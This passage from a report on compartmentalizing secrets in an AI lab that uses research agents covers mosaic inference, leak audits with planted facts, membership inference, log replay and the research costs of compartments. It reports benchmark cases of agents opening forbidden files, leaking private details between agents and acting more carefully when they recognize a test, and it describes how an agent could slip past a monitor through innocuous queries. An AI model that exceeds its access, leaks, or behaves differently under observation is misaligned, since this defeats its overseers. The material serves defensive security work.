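| Shared history, with any defender able to block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

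Sharing the history gave a good balance, because each defender could see what the others had already disclosed. At FrontierOrg, however, a shared history would combine information from every compartment, so it would need the same protection as the secrets. The attack consisted of looking up and joining records, and a monitor that recognizes such a sequence may miss an agent that asks two innocent questions and guesses the rest.

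The laboratory has an advantage over most other targets of mosaic inference, because an agent inside it has to test most of its guesses on the laboratory's own computers. Sixteen small training runs that differ only in four settings are easy to spot in a job log. But legitimate tuning looks much the same, so the simplest control is to block agents from running training jobs unless their tasks require it. Without training jobs, a HARBOR agent that only speeds up finished models could still suspect what ALPINE does, but it would struggle to confirm its suspicion.

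Telling agents not to draw sensitive conclusions is the weakest defense. The instruction failed in most of TOP-Bench's tasks, and a research agent has to connect scattered facts to be useful.

### Whether an easily found secret deserves a compartment

A skeptic could reply that if an agent can work out a secret from scraps of information, competitors' agents will soon work it out too, so the compartment only slows down FrontierOrg's own work. This objection is strong when the agent used only public information, but weaker when the agent relied on internal logs and budgets, which competitors don't have.

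FrontierOrg can tell the two cases apart by running its own version of the Nth Country Experiment. It would give fresh agents the public literature, a model that has learned nothing from ALPINE, and as much computing power as a competitor could spare. If most of them find the technique, the company should open the compartment. If they find it only after seeing internal documents, it should keep the compartment and restrict those documents. A few failures would not prove that a secret is safe, because a competitor may have better agents or keep trying for longer. Livermore's physicists were in the top quartile of the country's new doctorates, and the laboratory's staff doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

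Even a technique that outsiders can guess may be worth protecting for a while, because a guess does not show that the technique works at full scale. The Livermore physicists did not know that their bomb would have worked until people with access to the secret told them after their final briefing. A competitor with ten plausible ideas for a $400 million training run has a similar problem. It can shorten the list with small tests, but with ALPINE's results from large models it would know which idea to choose. For many techniques, those results may need to stay compartmentalized longer than the idea itself.

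## Testing whether the compartments hold

A compartment can fail without anyone noticing. An administrator may add a service account to the wrong group, or a transcript containing ALPINE's methods may end up in the general model's training data. To find such failures, FrontierOrg can use real credentials to try to open files, plant invented facts and look for them elsewhere, test what its models have learned, and use its logs to trace where information has moved.

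### Comparing authorization lists with real access

At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise laboratories to check regularly that each compartment's authorization list matches the settings in its access systems. For agents, the auditor should also test what each agent can actually open, because a search tool or shared service may give the agent files that the settings appear to block.

FrontierOrg could put a harmless test file at each of its three tiers in each of its four compartments, for a total of 12 files. If an instance may hold at most two compartments, there are 11 possible clearance sets and, with three tiers, 33 kinds of token. Trying every token on every file through five services, such as the file store, the search index and the code repository, takes 33 × 12 × 5 = 1,980 attempts, which software can make every night. A restricted SUMMIT token should open exactly two of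 the 12 files through each service. A token that opens too few files also needs fixing, because staff may lend blocked agents broader credentials.

The test should include expired tokens, sub-agents' tokens and damaged labels, because a system can do well on average and still do badly on one kind of input. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), one model made the right access decision 97% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time when the user's role label was damaged.

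The auditor should also count how often agents ask for files they aren't allowed to see, since this shows how much the compartments depend on the access system. A model's apparent respect for access limits is weak evidence that the compartments will hold. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reports that such models may fail when tested on real data or detailed policies.

HarnessAudit, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, health care and software engineering. The users' requests are harmless, but each task includes plausible files and tools that the agent should leave alone. Logs outside the agents' control record every tool call, file access and message. The table shows how well agents followed the rules; a score of 1 means no violations.

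| Rule | One agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Use only permitted tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Open only permitted files and records | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Share only permitted information | Not tested | 0.58 |
| Message only permitted colleagues | Not tested | 0.84 |

Agents in teams usually wrote to the right colleagues but told them too much. More than half of the agents in a typical task broke at least one rule. Models that completed more tasks did not necessarily follow the rules better. Running in the same software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks but 0.17 for file access, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.71. Newer models may behave better, but an auditor who checks only task completion would miss these violations.

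### Planting invented facts

An invented fact is a good tracer because no agent can learn it from public sources. If a HARBOR agent states a fact that exists only in ALPINE, information has crossed the boundary. AgentLeak, a benchmark by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), uses three kinds of invented item that FrontierOrg could copy.

| Kind of item | Example for ALPINE | How to find it |
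|---|---|---|
| Unique marker | An experiment named "brindle-7741" | Exact text search |
| Realistic value | A warm-up period of 1,370 steps | Search for the number and its format |
| Finding in plain words | Crashed runs recover faster if they skip two batches | A model or person judges the meaning |

The test has five steps:

1. ALPINE's owner approves the facts and keeps a private list of them, so that nobody bases a real training run on one.
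2. The auditor plants different facts in ALPINE's documents, its agents' memory and its variant's training data. Whichever fact escapes then identifies the route.
3. The auditor questions ALPINE's own agents. If they can't find the facts, silence from other agents proves nothing.
4. The auditor questions agents in the other compartments directly, then gives them ordinary tasks in which a planted fact would help, such as repairing a script that keeps crashing.
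5. Software searches the agents' replies, messages, tool commands, memory, logs and files.

The planted facts must also be hard to guess. In 300 trials, lucky guesses would produce about 150 false hits for a yes-or-no fact, but only about 0.3 for a warm-up period that could plausibly take any of 1,000 values. To test for mosaic inference, the auditor can plant a fact in pieces, such as a job log and a budget sheet for an invented project that together imply its batch size.

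AgentLeak's results show why the search has to cover more than final answers. Its 1,000 scenarios typically gave agents 29 private details, only three of which the task required. When a team of agents did the work, unneeded details appeared in 27.2% of final answers, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But the teams also leaked such details in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and in shared memory in 46.7%. Across all three channels, 68.9% of runs leaked, so an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed three-fifths of the leaking runs.

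These rates don't predict FrontierOrg's because half of the scenarios included an attack, the models were mostly from 2024, and the benchmark counts any unneeded detail that one teammate sends another. Two agents in ALPINE may share such details with each other, but sending them to a HARBOR agent would be a real breach.

Exact searches are not enough to find leaks. On 1,000 labeled pieces of transcript, El Yagoubi and colleagues found 8% of the leaks by searching for unique markers, and 18% when they also searched for standard formats such as card numbers. Adding a language model to judge meaning raised this to 93%. Many of the leaked facts had no marker, so a marker search would do better in a test where every fact had one, but agents often paraphrase, and the search would still miss leaks where they didn't copy the marker.

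### How many trials are enough

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent trials and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The auditor can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. At 5,000 requests a day, a 1% leak rate would still mean about 50 leaks a day.

| Result | Highest leak rate consistent with it | Leaks per day at that rate |
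|---|---|---|
| No leaks in 300 trials | 1.0% | 50 |
| One leak in 300 trials | 1.6% | 79 |
| No leaks in 300 trials, but only 30 are independent | 9.5% | 475 |
| No leaks found in 300 trials, by a search that catches 8% | 12.4% | 620 |
| No leaks in 15,000 trials | 0.02% | 1 |

The third row could describe an auditor who asks 30 questions ten times each, if the agent answers each question nearly the same way every time. Varying the questions, tasks and planted facts is more informative than repeating them. Some repetition is still useful, because an agent may leak a fact on one attempt and not on the next. Existing guidance gives this variability little attention. Nguyen and colleagues checked 16 security frameworks for nine risk categories, and non-determinism had the weakest coverage.

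False alarms also take time. AgentLeak's full detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, so 300 clean replies would produce about 14 warnings for a person to check. The table assumes that everyday requests leak as often as test questions. Most everyday requests have nothing to do with ALPINE and probably leak less, but a determined employee could be better than the auditor at asking questions that cause leaks.

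### Measuring what a model has learned

For laboratories that build a variant for each compartment, Jayaraman and colleagues propose a measure called access advantage. The auditor asks a question about ALPINE with an ALPINE user's credentials, then asks the same question with the credentials of someone in an unrelated compartment. A relevance score between 0 and 1 rates each answer. The controls pass if the average difference reaches a chosen threshold α:

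average of [relevance with ALPINE access − relevance without it] ≥ α

The paper gives two versions. The utility gap index (UGI) uses a model's performance on a compartment's questions as the score. For compartments i and j, with U as the performance measure:

UGI = average over all pairs of |U(variant i on i's questions) − U(variant j on i's questions)|

When U is the share of word-for-word correct answers, Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 sufficient evidence that access control is working. But a large gap does not show that the wrong variant has learned nothing. Suppose ALPINE's variant correctly answers 80% of ALPINE's questions, SUMMIT's variant answers 30%, and a model that was not trained on ALPINE's documents answers 10%. The gap is 0.5, yet SUMMIT's variant has probably learned something from ALPINE. The formula also ignores the sign of the difference, so swapping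 the two adapters would not change the score. An auditor should keep the sign and also test a model that was not trained on the compartment's documents.

The domain distinguishability index (DDI) uses membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, often from how well the model predicts the text. The auditor loads variant i, scores documents from compartments i and j, and measures how well the scores separate the two sets. The DDI is the average separation over all pairs. A common measure of separation is the AUC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

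A high AUC on ALPINE's documents is a good sign only for ALPINE's own variant. To test SUMMIT's variant, the auditor should compare ALPINE's documents with similar documents that no model has seen, and the AUC should be close to 0.5.

A test with an AUC of 0.65, about the level that Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treated as a privacy weakness, gives weak evidence about one document but much stronger evidence about a batch. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, comparing the average score of 25 ALPINE documents with that of 25 others raises the AUC to about 0.97. The auditor should run the same test on a clean model. If that also gives 0.65, the two sets of documents probably differ in style, and the result is not evidence of a leak.

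Averages can also hide weak results in individual domains. On one set of factual questions, Jayaraman and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.98. When they set the threshold to misclassify 1% of the other domains' texts, the test identified 81% of the right domain's texts on average, but the standard deviation across domains was 34 percentage points.

A model may also have learned a fact that it rarely states. *DOMBA* measures "token exposure", which is based on how much a token's probability, relative to other tokens, changes between two models. If a clean model gives the planted value 1,370 a probability of 0.1% and the general model gives it 2%, few test answers would contain the number, but the twentyfold rise suggests that the general model may have learned it.

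The strongest test of the weights starts with a reference model that had the same training as the general model except for anything labeled ALPINE. The auditor compares the two on ALPINE questions, fine-tunes both on the same small sample of ALPINE's documents, and compares them again on facts that the sample neither states nor implies. Suppose they score as follows on 200 such questions:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
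|---|---|---|
| General model | 12% | 41% |
| Reference model | 11% | 18% |

Before fine-tuning, the models score equally poorly. Afterwards, their scores differ by 23 percentage points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9. The general model had retained knowledge that the first test did not reveal, which is how unlearning often fails.

The sample must be small and the same for both models. Roland and colleagues used 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, in their tests of GRAM. They warn that with much more data, even a model that had no earlier training on a subject would learn part of it. FrontierOrg should give both fine-tuned models ALPINE's label and delete them after the test.

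### Replaying the logs

The flow test checks whether secrets from several compartments have collected in one place. Software starts with an empty history for every person, project and data store, then works through the logs in chronological order. Each time information moves, the software adds the sender's compartments to the recipient's history. If an ALPINE agent and a SUMMIT agent both write to one project notebook, the notebook's history contains a forbidden pair, even though neither agent broke a rule by itself.

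The logs must record when each event happened. If someone copied the notebook to HARBOR's wiki after the ALPINE agent wrote in it, the wiki is contaminated, but an earlier copy would be clean. The logs must also record approvals, or the software can't distinguish a sanitized summary from a leak. Existing logs often lack both. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to replay agents' logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

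Asking a model to find the cause of a leak from the transcripts is a poor substitute. The same paper reports that on a benchmark of failures in agent teams, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

RAND's framework calls for an alert at ISL3 when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one destination. The auditor can test this by having three instances copy planted files into the same folder, first within a minute and then over several weeks. A monitor that checks each day separately may catch only the first attempt.

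### Fingerprints and canary traps

Two ISL4 measures help trace a leak. A fingerprint is a mark unique to one recipient's copy of a document. A canary trap changes the content instead, for example by giving each recipient a slightly different parameter setting. If one version appears outside the compartment, the laboratory can tell whose copy it was, but not whether that person leaked it or someone stole it.

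Six details with two versions each give 2⁶ = 64 different copies, enough for the 40 people on ALPINE's list. If all six details survive, they identify one recipient. If only four survive, they narrow the list to two or three people on average.

Agents are likely to erase the differences that identify each person's copy. An agent that summarizes a document discards unusual spacing and word choices, and may round both 4.13 million and 4.17 million to "about 4 million". It may replace an odd setting with the standard one from published papers. An orchestrator that receives two people's copies may combine them, so that the result either identifies neither person or points to someone innocent.

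Changes of meaning survive paraphrasing better than changes of wording. A false claim that one technique failed would probably appear in a summary, but it could also mislead ALPINE's own researchers, so canaries should go in details that no experiment depends on. The job service should load the real settings from a separate file that contains no canaries. Before relying on a canary, the auditor should have agents summarize and translate the marked copies, then check how many canaries remain.

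### Who should run the audit, and what a clean result leaves open

At ISL4, RAND recommends an independent assessment of each compartment. The assessors look for ways around its boundary, such as configuration mistakes, forgotten access paths and routine work that crosses between compartments. The laboratory ranks and tracks what they find, and a second assessment confirms that the repairs work. FrontierOrg should use different assessors for ALPINE and SUMMIT, because one team with full access to both would break the separation. Planted facts reduce this problem because assessors can test for them without reading real secrets.

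A clean audit cannot show that a secret has never leaked. The logs may not cover events before the audit, and they don't record conversations in a corridor. Planted facts test only the routes where the auditor put them. They also reveal little about whether an agent could work out a real technique, because the public literature contains clues to the technique but none to an invented number. An agent that recognizes a test may be more careful, which is one reason to hide most of the test questions in ordinary tasks.

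The result also applies only to the systems the auditor tested. A new base model, search index or tool can open another route. With six base models a year, an annual audit would leave five untested. FrontierOrg should repeat the access test every night, and the planted-fact and weights tests before each new model enters service.

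## What restricting agents costs in research output

Compartments slow research even when they work perfectly. No public study appears to have measured this effect on agents inside a frontier laboratory, so the evidence comes from wartime science, human staff and experiments with agents on other tasks. Each source covers only some of the six ways compartments reduce research output.

| Cost | Example at FrontierOrg | Where it would show up |
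|---|---|---|
| Missing context | A HARBOR agent tunes code for a design that LANTERN is about to drop | Fewer successful tasks |
| Waiting for approval | A SUMMIT agent stops until ALPINE answers its question | Longer projects |
| Duplicated work | ALPINE and LANTERN both test the same optimizer, which fails | More computing per result |
| Unnoticed errors | New data and new layer code pass their own tests but fail together | Failed training runs |
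| Lost combinations of ideas | Nobody sees that a HARBOR technique would also speed up training | Nowhere, because nobody records an idea that nobody had |
| Engineering | Staff maintain labels, tokens and separate servers | Salaries and hardware |

### Missing context

Wang and colleagues found that a model ranks proposed experiments more accurately when it can read records from other research settings. So the records that might let a HARBOR agent guess ALPINE's secret would also help with its ordinary work. Blocking tools can reduce research output more than withholding records does. In tests of FIDES, policy checks halved the share of tasks that an ordinary agent completed.

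*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
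| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

The last row comes closest to a test of sealed compartments, but it probably overstates how much they would reduce research output, because each agent knew only its own user's goals, whereas FrontierOrg can tell every team which projects matter most. Teams of every size did better when the researchers added a lead agent to direct the others. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent.

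Results from a second environment suggest that agents may need only a little shared information. Four users' agents competed to get code changes merged before a release. Separate agents achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with about 92% for a single agent. They reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the lowest-ranked change at the start, though this version had only five runs per scenario. FrontierOrg could send a similar ranking to every compartment without explaining the reasons for it.

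In a third environment, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. The facts about a patient's urgency were either all in one call or scattered across two to five calls. In the team version, each caller had a separate agent. The table shows the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Model | Facts together: one agent | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: one agent | Facts scattered: team |
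|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts widened the average gap between one agent and a team from about 6 percentage points to 20. These agents could still get the facts by messaging each other and reading shared notes. Compartments could do more damage, because an agent may have no way to get a fact it lacks.

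But missing information explains only part of the gap. In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team missed, the agent handling the patient had all the facts and still didn't make the booking. Stricter instructions raised that team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. If a laboratory's agents do worse after it adds compartments, it should therefore check their instructions before widening their access.

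### Isolation and duplicated work

Isolation harms some tasks much more than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the most isolated design, agents worked without talking to each other, and software joined their answers without comparing them. Their average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. The table shows how performance changed relative to a single agent.

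| Task | Isolated agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Command-line work | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office work | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can study a company's costs while another reads its regulatory filings. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. Tuning a kernel is also easy to divide, but diagnosing a failed training run is sequential like the planning task, so a laboratory can expect compartments to reduce research output only a little in the first kind of work and a great deal in the second.

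The experiment gave all the agents the same tools and did not withhold documents. Each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent, to keep total computing equal, so the results combine the effects of isolation and of having fewer steps. They also come from older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a task set. Newer models exceed that threshold more often, so a laboratory that splits a task for secrecy is now less likely to improve performance by doing so.

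In the study, isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures deserve little weight because error amplification had no significant effect on performance after the researchers controlled for other factors.

Kim and colleagues also measured duplicated work. Redundancy scores ranged from 0.41 for teams with an orchestrator to 0.50 for agents that talked freely, so free communication clearly did not eliminate duplication. The scores give only a rough idea of how much work was wasted, because the researchers describe them in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs.

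In a laboratory, training runs are the expensive work to duplicate. If ALPINE and LANTERN each spend 100 runs at $500 on the same failed optimizer, the second team wastes $50,000. FrontierOrg could have software compare planned experiments and alert a research director cleared for both compartments when two match. Alerting the teams would reveal to each what the other was trying.

### Errors that nobody is placed to notice

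Agents with narrow assignments may overlook problems in the whole system even when they have access to all of it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026), agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. Both setups had two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000.

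With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. Programs that missed more patients also cost less to run, so these differences reflect a change in priorities as well as a loss of quality.

The agents' behavior is better evidence that errors went unnoticed. Restricted teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they knew. Across all five models, the gap in the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points. Accounting for these three behaviors reduced it to 4. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

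Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file.

All the agents in this experiment shared one workspace, so they could have looked beyond their own assignments. Compartments would forbid that, and would also rule out the remedy of an agent that can inspect and change everything. FrontierOrg can keep part of that remedy by having its job service test the assembled system after every change and report failures under code names. A named person cleared for every compartment involved should still be responsible for the result, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents often ignored problems outside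 their own tasks. Their experiments used only Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

### Waiting and engineering

Access restrictions have delayed human staff, though nobody has published figures. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that information tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but the account is second-hand and doesn't indicate how many projects were late or by how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect constraints on daily work to become noticeable at ISL3. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when critical systems are down.

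For agents, the delay depends on how often a project has to stop and wait for a person. Suppose an agent needs ten steps of three hours each, and two of them require an approved answer that takes six hours to arrive. The project takes 42 hours instead of 30, or 40% longer. FrontierOrg can use its computers for other tasks in the meantime, so its total output falls by less than this, but the result still arrives late. Grouping questions for review, which saved reviewer hours in the earlier example, can make each agent wait longer.

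Engineering costs are easier to estimate. Training four adapters would cost FrontierOrg about $4.8 million a year, and separate servers would cost more. Staff may be the larger expense. If the company moves 8 of its 400 researchers to work on labels, credentials and audits, it loses 2% of its research staff, in addition to any time lost to delayed requests.

### Lost combinations of ideas

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, argued about how much compartmentalization hindered research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the scientists designing the bomb had to discuss its problems across divisions, so he held regular colloquia for them. Groves saw the colloquia as a security risk but let them continue.

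Los Alamos lost its deputy director over the dispute. Oppenheimer had chosen the physicist Edward Condon for the post, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early days. Condon clashed with Groves over security and soon resigned, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon*.

Los Alamos let its scientists discuss their work openly and built working bombs in less than three years. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Nobody ran the same project with stricter compartmentalization, so the case can't show how many months open discussion saved or whether tighter restrictions would have stopped Fuchs.

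The Manhattan Project shows that one project can combine narrow compartments with open discussion. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work was only one of many critical components. Operators at Oak Ridge could do their jobs without knowing what the work was for, while designers at Los Alamos needed to talk to each other. FrontierOrg could likewise put closely linked design problems into one larger compartment and keep routine production work in narrow ones.

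Better statistical evidence comes from wartime patents. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied about 11,200 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War, covering about one in 25 patent applications. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions and delayed their patents. Because officials tended to choose important inventions, a simple comparison with other patents would mislead. Gross instead compared patents filed late in the war, which stayed secret only briefly, with those filed earlier, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*.

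Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time, apparently because fewer people had built on them. Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. A case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that secrecy also delayed products. But the policy did protect the inventions, since new technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war.

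The fall in later citations is the most relevant finding for a laboratory, because it shows that people could not build on ideas they could not read. The companies' move into other fields is less relevant, because they had lost patent rights and sales, whereas ALPINE can still use its own discoveries in FrontierOrg's models. Gross studied secrecy that separated companies from each other and from the public, so the size of the effect may be quite different between teams that share an employer.

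### What agents make cheaper

Compartments are less burdensome for agents than for people in several ways. A researcher who joins ALPINE needs screening, training, a nondisclosure agreement and perhaps weeks to learn the project. An agent instance needs an access token and, at the prices assumed earlier, about 40 cents' worth of background reading. If HARBOR needs extra help for an afternoon, FrontierOrg can start fifty instances and wipe them that evening.

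Agents can also draft sanitized summaries. If a researcher needs 30 minutes to write one, the 500 free-text answers in the earlier example would take 250 hours a day. Checking agents' drafts at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. The saving depends on careful review, because models often leave sensitive facts in the text they redact.

Wiping an instance also erases whatever it learned by accident. A person who moves from HARBOR to LANTERN may recognize an old problem in a new setting months later. FrontierOrg could replace some of these chance connections by clearing a new instance for both compartments, asking it to look for useful combinations, and sending its suggestions to someone on both lists. Running this search every night for each permitted pair of compartments would take little compute, but nobody has shown that it would find the kind of ideas that people find by talking.

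### When protection is worth the delay

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed about the facts of this trade-off, and few denied that security was needed or that strong security was expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense in a particular organization. On physical measures such as shielded rooms, opinion partly followed professional background. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted these measures were worth the money, while most people from intelligence agencies thought them essential against foreign states.

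A simple rule makes the disagreement easier to examine. Let p₀ be the yearly probability of theft without compartments and p₁ the probability with them. Let L be the number of months of lead that a theft would cost, and s the fraction by which compartments slow research. Compartments are worth having if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > 12 × s

Suppose compartments would reduce FrontierOrg's risk of a theft from 30% to 10% a year, and a theft would shorten its lead by six months. Compartments would then save an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months a year. A 10% slowdown in research would lose the same amount, so the company should accept compartments only if they slow research by less than that. A 5% slowdown would lose 0.6 months a year, and a 15% slowdown would lose 1.8.

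| Fall in yearly theft probability | Lead at stake: 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10 percentage points | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 percentage points | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The percentages in the table are the largest slowdowns worth accepting.

FrontierOrg should apply the rule to each added control separately. Suppose basic compartments reduce the risk from 30% to 18% and slow research by 3%, and stricter ones reduce the risk further to 10% but slow research by another 6%. The stricter controls save only 0.48 months and lose 0.72, so the company would do better to stop at the basic compartments. It could miss this if it evaluated only the whole package, which saves 1.2 months and loses 1.08.

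Every input to the rule is uncertain. Nobody can measure the probability of theft directly, and a thief without enough computing power may gain little from a stolen recipe. The rule also leaves out harm to the public, which may matter more than the company's lead if the secret would help someone build dangerous systems. Finally, it treats a guaranteed delay as equal to an uncertain loss of the same average size. A company that could not survive losing its lead should accept a larger slowdown than the rule suggests.

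A laboratory can estimate part of s. It could have agents repeat finished tasks, some with their usual access and some with every document they ask for, in a sealed environment that it wipes afterwards. If about 70% of tasks succeed, measuring the difference in success rates to within 3 percentage points would take roughly 1,800 tasks in each group. FrontierOrg runs 2,000 sessions a day, so it could finish the test in about two days. The test would measure the effect of missing context but not of lost ideas, and a fall in completed tasks does not translate directly into months of delay.

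### Short-lived secrets and faster research

The value of L depends on how soon competitors would find the technique themselves, and AI may be shortening that time. The main public evidence on the pace of research inside a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

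According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate partly on an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Google reported in October that its own research had not accelerated significantly.

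Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. The redactions limit how well outsiders can judge an estimate that would help them decide how much secrecy is worthwhile.

If research doubles in speed everywhere, competitors might rediscover a technique in three months instead of six. Compartments would then save FrontierOrg 0.6 months a year instead of 1.2, and the largest acceptable slowdown would fall from 10% to 5%. If only FrontierOrg speeds up, competitors still need six months. A technique that improves research agents could become more valuable to steal, since a thief could use it to make further discoveries.

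Faster agents also lose proportionally more time to human approval. In the ten-step project, doubling the agents' speed cuts their working time from 30 hours to 15, but the two approvals still take 12 hours, so the delay grows from 40% of the working time to 80%. Unless reviewers get faster too, a laboratory has to let software answer more routine questions as its agents improve.

Compartments should therefore have an end date. Suppose ALPINE's compartment protects one technique, reduces the yearly theft risk by 20 percentage points, and slows FrontierOrg's research by 5%. Under the rule, the compartment is worth keeping only while a theft would reduce FrontierOrg's lead by more than 12 × 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 3 months. If that loss starts at six months and shrinks by one month each month, FrontierOrg should open the compartment to its other teams after three months, even though the technique is still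 worth hiding from competitors.
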